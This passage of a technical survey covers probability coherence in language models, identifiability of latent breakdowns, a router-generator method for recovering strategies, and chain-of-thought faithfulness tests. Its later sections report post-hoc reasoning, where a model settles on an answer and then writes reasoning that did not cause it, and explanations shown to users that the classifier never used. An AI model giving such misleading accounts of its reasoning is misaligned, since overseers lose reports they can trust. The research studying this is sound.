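*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compares seven recent models' direct answers with the weighted sums of their answers about the parts. In one question, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from each source's track record whether it is careful or careless. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance is 30.7%. The model estimates each of these probabilities in a separate conversation.

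Other questions are about machine faults, or about claims that are true only if several linked statements are all true. Some questions give the model every number it needs, and others use only words such as "usually".

Potash measures the gap in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, and the museum gap is 0.73. Potash also asks some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that persist across wordings from variation caused by the wording.

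| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation between wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
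| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap because it comes from a smaller set of questions and gives more weight to large gaps. It is based on only 83 comparisons per model, and the evidence that it is above zero is clear only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

The two most coherent models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had average gaps of less than 2 percentage points, so a gap of 16 points would be unusual for them. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them. Gemini's tended to persist across wordings.

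All seven models gave weights that summed almost exactly to one, so passing that check is weak evidence that the parts match the direct answer. The gaps between the two were widest when the information was given only in words and several linked statements all had to be true (0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini). On verbal questions about a single machine fault, the same two models had gaps of only 0.11 and 0.08. When a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

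Because every question had a correct answer, Potash could also check whether the direct answer or the parts were wrong when there was a gap. It was more often the direct answer for Gemini and the parts for Haiku and DeepSeek, with DeepSeek's errors mainly in the weights. Across all questions, the parts were closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. A large gap is still a useful warning. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less, partly because two very different numbers can't both be right.

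### Updating on evidence

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested updating in raw text predictors. In one example, a speaker has a favourite author, and the evidence is that the speaker likes reading subtle irony. For any two authors $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

$$\log\frac{P(c_1|x)}{P(c_2|x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x|c_1)}{P(x|c_2)}$$

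The left side is how far the evidence shifted the model between the two authors. The right side is how far it should have shifted the model, given the probability the model assigns to the evidence under each author. The researchers read all of these probabilities from the model's tokens. Their measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 comparisons in ten categories.

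They tested models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The coefficient rose from 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 140 million parameters to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Across all the models, it correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six standard benchmarks.

A model can get a high coefficient even if its updates are the wrong size. A model that always updated exactly half as much as it should would get a perfect 1. Every model in the study updated too little, and the largest Qwen model updated about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Imran and colleagues rejected a measure based on the size of the error because a model that gave every word the same probability would get a perfect score. They tested no assistants and no model above about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend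 to the systems people use in 2026.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested two older assistants, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both became more confident when they received correct supporting evidence, as they should. Irrelevant text should leave confidence unchanged, but on science questions it lowered GPT-4o's average stated confidence from 0.93 to 0.86. This comparison is looser than the one by Imran and colleagues because each model rated its confidence in whichever answer it gave, and irrelevant text sometimes changed that answer.

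### Betting against a forecaster

Another way to measure incoherence is to treat a model's probabilities as betting odds. If they are incoherent, a trader can place a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this method on forecasts of stock returns. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to a small move in either direction, though the two parts add up to only 0.7833. A trader could bet on each part and against the combination to guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

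The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold across 15 models, while their forecasting accuracy hardly differed. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. Adding a relevant news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent, but to a lesser extent.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested older models' forecasts on prediction-market questions against ten logical rules. It counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the total-probability check 47% of the time and the rewording check 56% of the time. Potash's results suggest that newer models do much better, but the questions and thresholds were too different for a direct comparison.

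### Training a model to be coherent

Abram Demski, who mainly works on the theory of rational agents, proposes making coherence a goal of training. He thinks raw text predictors are excellent statistical models and that post-training distorts them. A chatbot asked for news articles from 2030, for example, could produce a serious extrapolation, science-fiction clichés or text meant to please the user.

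His alternative is to label the training text with facts such as its author, date and topic, and to train the model on queries about it. Each query combines some data with an instruction, such as "infer the date". The training would then make the answers fit together in several ways:

- Queries invert each other. If the model writes a text for a given date, it should infer the same date from that text. Summarizing and elaborating should also reverse each other. Training would penalize any mismatch between one direction and what Bayes' rule implies from the other.
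- The model can condition on several labelled facts at once, and draws no conclusions from which labels are present. If most of the labelled authors in the training data wrote academic papers, adding an author's name should not make the text more academic.
- Chained queries match direct ones. Asking for a person's father, and then for that man's father, should give the same result as asking for the paternal grandfather.
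- Paraphrasing an instruction leaves the answer distribution unchanged.
- The model can answer direct questions about its own probabilities. It could then report that it would answer yes to the museum question 59% of the time, without anyone having to sample its replies.

Demski calls this a sort of honesty, meaning that users know what they are getting, not that the model always tells the truth. If a model can recognize that its imitation of an author is poor, it knows something about the author's style that it failed to use when writing. In his example, Claude summarized his brother's email style and then used the summary to write emails that sounded nothing like his brother. Training the model so that summarizing and writing invert each other would push it to use what it knows. Similarly, if rewording a question changes the answer, users are getting something other than what they asked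 for.

He also cautions that researchers don't know exactly how these models generalize, so a model with a "2030" label might still draw on science fiction. A summary can make the original text easier to reconstruct without describing it accurately. Training a model to answer questions about itself could also make it more aware of its own situation, which he considers dangerous but thinks is already happening.

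Nobody appears to have built the complete system. The closest large project is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. It would label most training text as claims someone made, not as facts, and it could answer a question either directly or by averaging over hypotheses. Its training would penalize inconsistent probabilities. The paper gives requirements for the labelling step but no finished algorithm, and its main contribution is a mathematical argument about safety.

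Smaller experiments have trained for coherence alone. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, penalized models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters whenever a simulated trader could profit from their answers. In the first version, half of the training runs produced uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. But the 7-billion-parameter model was both nearly perfectly coherent and nearly certain on most questions, and a model can be both while often being wrong.

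A model can also be coherent by never favoring either outcome. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the checks for total probability, rewording and negation. When they corrected GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

### From incoherence to unfaithfulness

The 0.16 gap may seem to prove that the museum breakdown is unfaithful. The argument would run as follows:

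1. If the breakdown is faithful, the model reached its direct answer by averaging over the two schedules with the stated weights.
2. A model that did this would answer 0.59.
3. The model answers 0.75.
4. Therefore, the breakdown is not faithful.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can be false. The 0.75 may be an unusual sample or the result of one particular wording. A single comparison would be weak evidence for a model like GLM 5.3, whose gaps depend heavily on wording.

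The second premise assumes that the model reports its probabilities without distorting them. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, suggest how coherent probabilities could lead to incoherent reports. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather. The parts of an event tended to sum to more than the event itself, which also happens in people's judgements. One explanation of the human pattern is that people estimate a probability from a few mental samples and then pull the estimate toward 50%. If $\theta$ is the underlying probability, $N$ is the number of samples and $\beta$ is the strength of the pull, the average report is

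$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

The underlying museum probabilities are coherent, since 0.02 for "closes on Mondays but is open" and 0.57 for "opens daily and is open" add up to 0.59 for "open". With $N=8$ and $\beta=1$, the average reports would be 0.116, 0.556 and 0.572, so the parts would sum to 0.672, which is 0.10 more than the report for "open". That gap would come entirely from the reporting. Zhu and Griffiths only conjecture that language models work this way, and their experiments could not distinguish this explanation from one based on random noise.

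The first premise is too strict because a process can be incoherent and still have an accurate description. Suppose the model uses both schedules but gives too much weight to the likelier one, daily opening, treating its 60% probability as 78%. Its answer would be 0.75. A report that the model assigned daily opening a 60% probability but weighted it too heavily would be true, even though the numbers would fail the total-probability check. Changing the numbers to pass the check would make the report less faithful.

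Dragonevskiy proves that even a perfect text predictor can behave incoherently. Suppose 80% of people who write formally claim that the museum is open, and 80% of those who write informally claim that it is closed. A model that predicts this text perfectly will put 80% on "open" after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. It fails the rewording check because it has correctly learned that style is evidence about the author. An accurate account of its process would have to include that its predictions depend on style.

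A gap can still disprove a precise claim about how the model reached its answer. In one of Potash's questions, the records covered 300 batteries from two production lines. Technicians had charged some slowly and others quickly, depending partly on the line. The question was how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if charged slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro gave all the parts correctly, and together they imply 0.605. Its direct answer was 0.6735, exactly the share of slowly charged batteries in the records that kept their capacity. If DeepSeek had claimed that its direct answer took the production line into account, this match would be strong evidence against the claim, much stronger than the gap alone.

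It is also unsafe to infer faithfulness from coherence. A developer could train the museum model to choose weights that match its direct answer. It would then answer 0.75 and give Monday closures a weight of 0.22, even if it had relied entirely on the tourist district. Other sets of parts would fit 0.75 equally well. Training can also change how a model reaches its answer. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, trained a model on the outputs of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and it learned to behave in a nearly Bayesian way. They examined its middle layers and found that it encoded quantities from Bayes' rule and used the encoded belief "to a certain extent" when making recommendations. The model's coherent answers alone could not have established this.

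## Why many different breakdowns fit the same prediction

A breakdown can pass every coherence check and still be one of countless breakdowns that fit. The split over the museum's schedules adds up to 0.59, but so do splits over other variables:

| What the split is over | Weights | Chance of "open" in each case | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule (closes on Mondays / opens daily) | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.69 bits |
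| Season (winter / summer) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.45 / 0.73 | 0.06 bits |
| Letters in the visitor's name (odd / even number) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0 bits |
| The answer itself (open / closed) | 0.59 / 0.41 | 1 / 0 | 0.98 bits |

The last column shows the mutual information between each variable and the answer, out of 0.98 bits of entropy in the replies. The number of letters in a name carries no information about the answer, but a model could split its prediction that way without breaking any rule of probability. Splitting by the answer itself removes all the uncertainty but explains nothing, because it only repeats the answer.

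Some of these splits can be true together. A model could take both the schedule and the season into account, and each split would then describe part of what the model does. Splits conflict when they give different numbers for the same variable. For example, an earlier split gave daily opening a 70% weight and an 80% chance of "open". That split also gives a total of 0.59, but its numbers contradict the top row of the table.

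The number of such rivals is infinite. If the two cases have weights $w$ and $1-w$, and the chances of "open" are $a$ and $b$, the only requirement is

$$wa + (1-w)b = 0.59$$

which is one equation with three unknowns. Even if the weight of a Monday closure is fixed at 0.4, the chance of "open" under it could be anything from 0 to 1. The chance under daily opening would then lie somewhere between 98% and 32%. The answer distribution alone doesn't determine the mixture behind it.

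### Data that could settle the parts

Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) gives the standard definition, which is that a model is identifiable if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. Mixture models never strictly meet this definition, because swapping the names of two hidden classes leaves the distribution unchanged, but statisticians usually treat the swapped versions as the same.

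A single yes/no answer can't identify a mixture even in this looser sense. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference and Imputation for Incomplete Categorical Data* (2017) cites a proof that a mixture over one variable is identifiable only if each observation covers enough trials from the same hidden class, and one trial is never enough. The ambiguity doesn't affect that paper's method, which uses only the overall distribution, and this is the same for every mixture that fits, but explaining a prediction requires knowing the parts of the mixture.

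Asking the museum question in thousands more conversations would only make the 59% more precise, because if the model did settle on a schedule before answering, it would do so afresh in each conversation. Several answers that depend on the same hidden schedule would be more useful. Allman and colleagues prove that a mixture is usually identifiable from three or more observed variables, provided they are independent once the hidden class is known and certain other conditions hold.

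Suppose the model answers three questions in one conversation, about whether the museum, its café and its shop will be open on Monday. For simplicity, assume that within each case all three have the same chance of a yes. All three answers would be yes 51% of the time under the schedule split ($0.4 \times 0.05^3 + 0.6 \times 0.95^3$), 24% under the season split and 21% under the split by letters. The splits give the same probability for each single answer but differ in how often the answers coincide.

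The guarantee has exceptions. If two classes are identical, as in the split by letters, their individual weights could be anything. Comparing the numbers of unknowns and measurements doesn't always reveal a problem. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes/no variables. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent measurements, but infinitely many sets of parameters fit the same data. Their results also assume that the number of classes is known.

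A language model probably violates the independence assumption too. Once it has written that the museum will be open, it may write the same about the café to be consistent. Three matching answers would then be common even if no schedule lay behind them. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a further difficulty with very flexible models. Without restrictions on the hidden variable or on the function that turns it into data, the data don't even determine the number of components.

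### A router and a generator

Since many splits will always fit a language model's output, the practical problem is to select a useful one. In 2026, researchers published a method that tries to do this for the strategies a model follows when it solves problems, such as the order in which it adds up a list of numbers. The method doesn't ask the model to describe its strategies. It trains a modified copy of the model to play two roles:

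- The router, $r(z|x)$, reads the prompt and gives a probability distribution over codes, which are meant to stand for strategies.
- The generator, $g(y|x,z)$, reads the prompt and one code, and writes a response.

The generator's responses, averaged over the codes, should have the same distribution as the original model's. In the main experiments, each code is a list of 64 numbers, which the software inserts into the generator's input as if it were an extra token.

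Training also uses an encoder, $q(z|x,y)$, and repeats four steps:

1. The original model, whose weights never change, responds to a problem.
2. The encoder reads the problem and the response, and infers a code.
3. The generator receives the problem and the code. The lower the probability it gives to the original response, the higher its loss.
4. A penalty is added if the encoder's distribution over codes differs from the router's, since the router will later have to choose a code without seeing any response.

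The standard objective for training such a system combines the generator's loss and the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g(y|x,z)\right] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x,y)\,\|\,r(z|x)\right)$$

Here KL measures the difference between the two distributions over codes, and $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts.

### Why the code goes unused

With this objective, the system tends to ignore the code. The generator starts as a copy of the original model, so it already produces the right distribution without a code. At the usual setting of $\beta = 1$, using one doesn't improve the objective.

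If the router and generator fit each museum split perfectly, all four splits have the same loss of 0.98 bits at $\beta = 1$. Splitting by the schedule leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the answer but adds a penalty of 0.69 bits for transmitting the schedule. Splitting by the number of letters leaves all 0.98 bits of uncertainty and adds no penalty.

A smaller $\beta$ favours codes that carry information, but not necessarily about the strategy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is 0.98 bits for the letters, 0.92 for the season, 0.36 for the schedule and 0.10 for the answer itself, so the split that merely repeats the answer has the lowest loss. In practice, the researchers tried the standard objective with $\beta$ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in models that started from random weights, and it did poorly with all of them.

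The problem is older than language models. In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023), Wang, Blei and Cunningham proved that observing the data leaves beliefs about a hidden variable unchanged exactly when the variable makes no difference to the probability of the data. In one example, they fitted a flexible two-cluster model to 5,000 points from two well-separated clusters. The model could fit the points as well as possible either by recovering the true clusters or by making each of its clusters a copy of the whole dataset, so a better training algorithm wouldn't necessarily find the true clusters. The second solution corresponds to the museum split with 0.59 in both cases.

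### Weighting the surprising tokens

The 2026 method changes the objective in two ways. It measures the generator's loss as a fraction of the original model's average loss, so that 1 means the code has not helped. It also gives more weight to tokens that the original model found surprising. The surprisal of token $y_t$ is

$$b_t = -\log p(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point, and the token's weight is proportional to $b_t^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 1$, a token with a surprisal of 1 bit counts ten times as much as one with 0.1 bits. A correction keeps the loss of a generator that ignores the code at its original level, so the new weights can't lower the loss by themselves.

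The idea is that surprising tokens often occur where strategies diverge. To add 3, 7, 2 and 8, a model might write "3+7=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=20" if it works from left to right, or "3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20" if it adds in pairs. Both solutions begin with 3+7=10, but the next number is 10 in the first and 2 in the second. If the model uses the two strategies equally often, that number has 1 bit of surprisal, and the rest of the solution is almost entirely predictable. A code that identifies the strategy removes the uncertainty at this point, which is where the objective now gives the most credit for removing it.

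### Testing the method on known strategies

Nobody has a list of the strategies that an ordinary language model uses, so the researchers built models whose strategies they knew. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, on worked solutions to six kinds of problem. Each kind had three strategies, which appeared equally often:

| Problem | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Adding four numbers | Left to right; right to left; in pairs |
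| Sorting five numbers | Bubble sort; insertion sort; merge sort |
| Finding a shortest path on a grid | Right first; down first; alternating |
| Solving a linear equation | Subtract, then divide; divide, then subtract; inverse operations |
| Converting a number to another base | Repeated division; via binary; decomposition |
| Adding two three-digit numbers | Carrying from right to left; partial sums from left to right; rounding |

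They then froze these models and trained a router and generator on the models' responses. A program could check whether any solution was valid and identify its strategy. The researchers used these strategy labels only for evaluation, so the router and generator had to learn the strategies without them.

Before that training, they tested whether the frozen models already held information about the strategy. Probes could read the strategy from the models' activations in much of the benchmark, especially at the positions where the strategies differed in the text. So the models held this information, but not as a variable that someone could set or transfer to another problem.

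Two scores measured the result. Distributional Fidelity is the share of the new system's responses that are valid solutions using a known strategy. Strategy Alignment is how often solutions to two problems of the same kind follow the same strategy when the generator uses the same code for both. The router chooses that code for one of the two problems. With three equally common strategies, a generator that ignored the code would score about one third on Strategy Alignment.

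In both Qwen models, the standard and new objectives preserved fidelity, but only the new one produced codes that matched the strategies. Across all methods, runs with lower surprisal-weighted loss tended to have higher alignment.

The researchers also reversed the weights so that the most predictable tokens counted most. This lowered alignment, which suggests that the improvement came from emphasizing surprising tokens, not just from treating tokens unequally.

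Neither the fidelity score nor the alignment score measures how often the system uses each strategy. A generator that always added from left to right would score perfectly on both. Training discourages this, because the original responses include all three strategies and the generator is penalized for giving any of them a low probability. But a mixture consists of both strategies and their weights, and the two scores don't establish that the router gives each strategy the right weight.

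### Codes that change their meaning

Strategy Alignment tests a stricter requirement than splitting each prediction correctly. Suppose code 1 meant "closed on Mondays" for a question about one museum and "open daily" for a question about another. Each split could be accurate, but a reader could never learn what code 1 meant. In the researchers' terms, a system weakly recovers the strategies if it separates them correctly for each prompt, even if the codes swap between prompts. It strongly recovers them only if each code stands for the same strategy across all prompts.

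When one system learned all six tasks together, the codes kept their meaning only within each task. The same region of codes could stand for different strategies in different tasks, perhaps adding in pairs in one and merge sort in another, so a reader would have to interpret the codes separately for each task. A linear classifier couldn't tell the pooled strategies apart using only the codes, but it could when also given the task. The alignment score doesn't penalize this inconsistency because it always compares two problems from the same task.

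### When training must find the strategy

The researchers also prove a theorem about when the method will recover the intended strategy. It gives each encoder $q$ the score

$$J(q) = I(Y;Z|X) - \frac{A(q)}{1-\beta}$$

The information term $I$ is how much the code reveals about the response beyond what the prompt already does. The cost $A$ combines the complexity of the best available router and generator for that encoder with how poorly they fit it. The theorem has four main conditions:

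- The prompt and the finished response together determine the strategy.
- The available encoders include one that identifies the strategy perfectly.
- $\beta$ is less than 1.
- The perfect encoder has a higher score than every encoder whose codes differ from the true strategies by more than a chosen amount.

If these conditions hold, any encoder that minimizes the loss (including the complexity penalty) will match the true strategies to within the chosen amount, though it may name the codes differently. With a limited number of responses, the measured loss must also be close enough to the true loss, which takes more responses when the gap between the scores is smaller.

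Most of the difficulty is in the condition about scores, which assumes that the right split scores better than the wrong ones. In the museum example, the answer itself carries 0.29 bits more information than the schedule. At $\beta = 0.1$, the schedule would score better only if its cost were lower by more than 0.26 bits. That could happen if one simple rule about schedules also explained the model's answers about the café, the shop and other museums. Without such an advantage, a superficial feature of the response, such as its length or formatting, can score better, which the researchers give as an example of how the method fails.

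The condition about finished responses is also strong. A worked sum shows the order in which the model added the numbers, but a one-word yes doesn't show which schedule the model assumed, if any. So the theorem wouldn't apply to the museum question.

The researchers caution that their benchmark consists of artificial tasks with known strategies, and that they don't know how well the method would work for open-ended reasoning. They call their theory preliminary because they haven't worked out how its selection rule relates to actual training. They also reported each method's best run over several values of $\beta$, and someone without strategy labels might not be able to tell which run was best.

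### From codes to words

The experiments did not involve a model describing its own strategies, so they are not direct evidence about models breaking down their own predictions. But the reasons many breakdowns fit the same prediction don't depend on how someone obtains the breakdown. A model that offers hypotheses about the museum's schedule is also choosing one of infinitely many breakdowns that fit.

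A breakdown in words can also include a variable that doesn't affect the prediction. If a model named the season as a hypothesis but answered yes 59% of the time whether the prompt mentioned January or July, the season would be as irrelevant as the number of letters in the visitor's name. The ambiguity measure from Hou and colleagues would be zero.

Words have one advantage over a list of 64 numbers, since "closes on Mondays" has an ordinary meaning that doesn't depend on the prompt. But the model may not use the phrase consistently. The phrase might lower the share of yes replies to 5% for one museum and 40% for another. A public holiday could justify such a difference, but if the effect varied without a good reason, the phrase would make the model's behaviour seem more regular than it is.

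The 2026 method also differs in having an explicit rule for selecting a split. When we ask a model for hypotheses, nobody knows why it gives the schedule rather than the season. It may be because people often mention schedules when they discuss museums, whether or not the schedule affects the model's own answers.

An earlier system shows how a readable explanation can stop matching the variable behind a prediction. In *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained one model to write explanations and another to use them when classifying sentences. One dataset had 7,016 labelled training sentences but only 203 human-written explanations, so they treated the missing explanations as hidden variables. They trained the two models alternately, and the classifier's predictions helped determine which explanations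 the other model learned to write.

Zhou and colleagues wanted partly to connect explanations with predictions. They objected that when researchers train the two parts separately, nothing guarantees that the explanations reflect how the classifier makes its decisions. Yet when their own classifier received a new sentence, it used explanations from ten similar sentences. The other model wrote an explanation for the user only after the classifier had predicted a label, so the user read an explanation that the classifier had not used. Zhou and colleagues chose this order because explanations written without a label were often irrelevant or misleading.

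### Evidence that could choose between rivals

New inputs can distinguish between splits that agree on the original prompt. One of the two conflicting schedule splits predicts 95% yes replies after the visitor mentions that the museum opens daily, and the other predicts 80%. About 120 replies to the changed prompt would usually be enough to tell which prediction is closer.

A split is easier to refute if its parts must stay the same across many prompts than if they only have to fit a single 59%. Suppose someone claims that the model always answers yes 5% of the time for museums that close on Mondays and 95% for those that open daily, and that only the weights vary between museums. The model's total would then always be between 5% and 95%, so a museum for which it answered yes 99% of the time would contradict the claim.

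Interventions provide another kind of evidence. The router and generator make it easy to replace the code and see whether the strategy changes. If it does, the trained copy uses the code. That doesn't show that the original model chose its strategy the same way, because the copy has extra components and altered weights. Testing the original would require changing its input or activations. The same applies to testing the reasons a model gives for its answers.

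Internal measurements can rule out some competing breakdowns. If no probe could find the season in a model's activations, a split over seasons would be harder to believe. A probe that did find it would be weaker evidence for the split, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that even a computation that affects the output may be only one of several that produce it together.

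Internal evidence can also fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation of a given type. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a rule that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers tested two different algorithms for XOR by changing intermediate values in both the algorithm and the network and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several different places.

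The result shows that more than one algorithm can get a perfect score on a causal test of the same network. But these networks are tiny, so it doesn't show how often this happens in a large language model. Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour or allows people to control it. The other is to adopt stricter criteria or check each explanation against several kinds of evidence.

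## Breaking an answer into reasoning steps

The splits over schedules and seasons left doubt about whether the model had used those variables when it answered. Written reasoning is a latent variable that people can read, and the model produces it before the answer, which removes part of this doubt. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

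### An exact average over possible texts

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the process as two draws. The model samples a reasoning text $r$ given the prompt $x$, and then samples an answer $y$ given both. The mixture formula therefore holds exactly, with $r$ in place of $z$:

$$p(y|x) = \sum_r p(r|x)\,p(y|x,r)$$

The sum runs over every text the model could have written. Suppose the museum model reasons before each of its 1,000 replies. Half of its texts focus on the tourist district, and 98% of those lead to a yes. The other half focus on Monday closures, and 20% of those lead to a yes. The two groups contribute 49 and 10 percentage points, for a total of 59%. Splitting the answer this way requires no stated weights or changes to the prompt, only sorting the replies the model has already given.

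As with any split, the parts must add up. They would do so even if the model answered yes 59% of the time whatever the text contained. The model still has the prompt when it answers, so it could compute its answer while reading the question and then write a text that leads to it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this post-hoc reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and point out that writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't make the reasoning the cause of the answer.

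The formula also doesn't explain the weights $p(r|x)$. Even if the answer depends entirely on the text, something in the prompt that the text never mentions could have influenced whether the model wrote about the tourist district or Monday closures in a given reply.

### Cutting the text and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues interfered with a model's reasoning to find out whether its answers depended on that reasoning. They used an assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and sampled 100 reasoning texts per question. The texts averaged four sentences.

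In the cutting test, the researchers kept only the beginning of a piece of reasoning and had the assistant answer from that. If the assistant gives the same answer after one sentence as after four, the last three made no difference to the answer. In the mistake test, a language model put an error into one sentence, and the assistant continued the reasoning from there. One question stated that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the assistant clearly used the altered figure. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

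The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or altered a text:

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain from reasoning (points) | Cutting | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
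| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 82% | 2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Including the full reasoning text changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on the science questions in the table. This is probably because the model could already answer most of the science questions without reasoning. But an improvement in accuracy is a poor indicator of how much the answers depend on the reasoning. Reasoning hardly improved accuracy in logic, yet the answers there depended on it more than in any subject except algebra.

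Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning text with rows of dots, to test whether it helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute with. The dots did not improve accuracy. They then paraphrased the reasoning to test whether its exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss, and the paraphrase worked about as well as the original. They stress that each test rules out only one kind of failure. They also found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

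A model can also keep generating reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions research that found such cases by using probes on the model's activations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found an extreme case in small models that pass six sets of activations back to themselves instead of writing out steps. On two logic tasks, these models rarely needed any of the six to reach their final answer, while similar models that reasoned in text needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning tokens.

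The models without text were still trained on worked solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the models' good results on the logic tasks to this training. Training on intermediate steps can therefore improve a model's answers even if the model no longer uses the steps when it answers. On arithmetic problems, the models did need their intermediate activations, and the researchers could recover a correct written solution from those activations for 65% to 93% of the correct answers.

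All these tests change the model's input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls them contextual and distinguishes them from parametric tests, which remove the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and check whether the answer changes. A model's answer might not depend on the sentence "many museums close on Mondays" in its written reasoning because its weights already contain that information from training. Deleting the sentence would then have no effect, but removing the information from the weights might change the answer.

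### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Editing has two weaknesses. The model might never have written the new sentence itself, so its reaction may not reflect how it normally reasons. It can also restate a deleted idea a few lines later, which would make an important step seem unnecessary. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by having the model rewrite its own text.

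To measure the effect of sentence $S_i$, they keep everything before it and let the model continue from that point 100 times. They then take the continuations whose next sentence, $T_i$, has a different meaning, and compare the final answers with those that followed the original sentence:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A_{S_i})\right]$$

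Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, $A_{S_i}$ is the answer with the original sentence in place, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer with a different sentence there. Suppose the museum model answers yes in 80% of continuations after writing that museums in tourist districts often stay open, but in only 50% when it writes something else. The importance of the sentence is then 0.22, using natural logarithms.

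A stricter version counts only continuations in which the idea never comes back. Each time the idea reappears, the researchers resample from that point. The sentence's resilience is the number of attempts needed to get rid of the idea.

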